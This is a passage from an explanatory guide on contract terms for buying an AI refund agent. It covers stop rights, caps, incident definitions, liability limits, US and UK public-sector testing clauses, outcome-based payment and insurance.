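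The contract should give the buyer the right to stop the agent, and the buyer should test that this works before signing. It could switch the agent off in the middle of ten test refunds, then check that no more payments go out and that staff can see which refunds were complete. The contract should also set separate caps on the agent's running costs and on the refunds it may pay. The seller should pay any running costs above the cap.

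Incident terms usually concern security, and a duplicate payment after a lost reply is not a security breach, so the retailer has to define "incident" to include wrong payments, missing refunds and promises the agent could not keep. It may also want a deadline shorter than 72 hours, since the agent would handle about 4,900 more requests in that time.

An article in the National Law Review argues that a seller should not advertise an agent as ready for business use while refusing meaningful responsibility for its unauthorised actions. Limiting the seller's liability can have much the same effect as refusing it. Suppose a faulty update doubles every payment on a day with 1,500 refunds of $40. The retailer loses $60,000, but if the contract limits the seller's liability to one month's fees of $20,000, the retailer bears at least $40,000 of the loss. The GSA clause also caps what a contractor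 owes for removing a system after termination for cause, at 25% of the value of the affected order. These removal costs are separate from compensation for a wrong payment.

When the contract ends, the retailer needs a record of every refund the agent has paid or started. Otherwise the next system might treat a half-finished request as new and pay it again.

### Public contracts and testing

Under the GSA clause, the US government also "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of its choice. The clause leaves agencies to decide what to test and how thoroughly. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explains that an earlier draft, from March 2026, would have overridden sellers' own terms on AI. GSA has said that formal rulemaking, with public comment, will follow.

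UK public buyers can add testing terms through general contract documents. The Government Commercial Agency's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* purchasing agreement includes schedules for service levels and for an implementation plan and testing. Under the UK Government's *Model Services Contract* (2025), which is meant for complex services of any kind, a supplier achieves a test by passing it without any "Test Issues".

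That definition works well for software that gives the same result each time. An agent that fails in 1% of runs will pass a single-run test 99% of the time, so a public buyer has to write the number of runs into the test plan.

British rules also cover performance after the purchase. The Government Commercial Agency's *The Mid-Tier Contract* explains that for contracts over £5 million, a buyer normally has to set at least three performance indicators, and assess and publish the results at least once a year. A public body that bought a refund agent could make severe failures one of the indicators, but it would need to check them far more often than once a year.

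A June 2026 policy note adds national security to the considerations. According to Mondaq's *Procuring With Strategic Intent And A Focus On National Security*, central government bodies have to involve a lead department when they design certain AI purchases. These include purchases of systems that use sensitive personal information, where the AI is worth at least £5 million or is a substantial part of a purchase of that size.

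### Payment by outcome and insurance

Payment by outcome means the retailer pays the seller a fee only when the agent succeeds. The seller usually also bears the model costs of a run that continues far longer than it should. But the retailer still bears most of the damage from a wrong action. If the fee is $1 and the agent issues a $40 refund twice, the retailer saves at most $1 and loses $40.

A seller paid for each satisfied customer also has a reason to make the agent too generous with refunds. The contract should define success as a correct decision and a correct payment, and the amount the retailer owes should be based on a random sample of runs. If 4% of the paid outcomes in the sample were wrong, the retailer pays 4% less.

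Insurance is more useful for rare, large losses. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 million for each incident after the retailer covers the first $10,000. Fifty separate duplicates a month, at $50 each, cost $2,500, and the insurer would pay nothing. If the faulty update costs the retailer $60,000 in one day, the insurer would pay $50,000 if the policy treats all 1,500 extra payments as one incident, but nothing if it treats each payment as a separate incident.

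| | Payment by outcome | Insurance |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Fees for failed runs | Large losses within the policy's terms |
| What stays with the buyer | Wrong payments, harm to customers | Small losses, excluded causes, anything above the limit |
| What the buyer has to prove | That the outcome was wrong | The cause and size of the loss |

A policy might also exclude faults the buyer already knew about, or cover only the version of the agent that the insurer examined. The retailer should therefore ask whether a model update affects its cover, and whether a fault that the seller corrected after a failed trial counts as a known fault. To make a claim, the retailer would need the traces and payment records, which it might not have if the contract gives it no access to logs.
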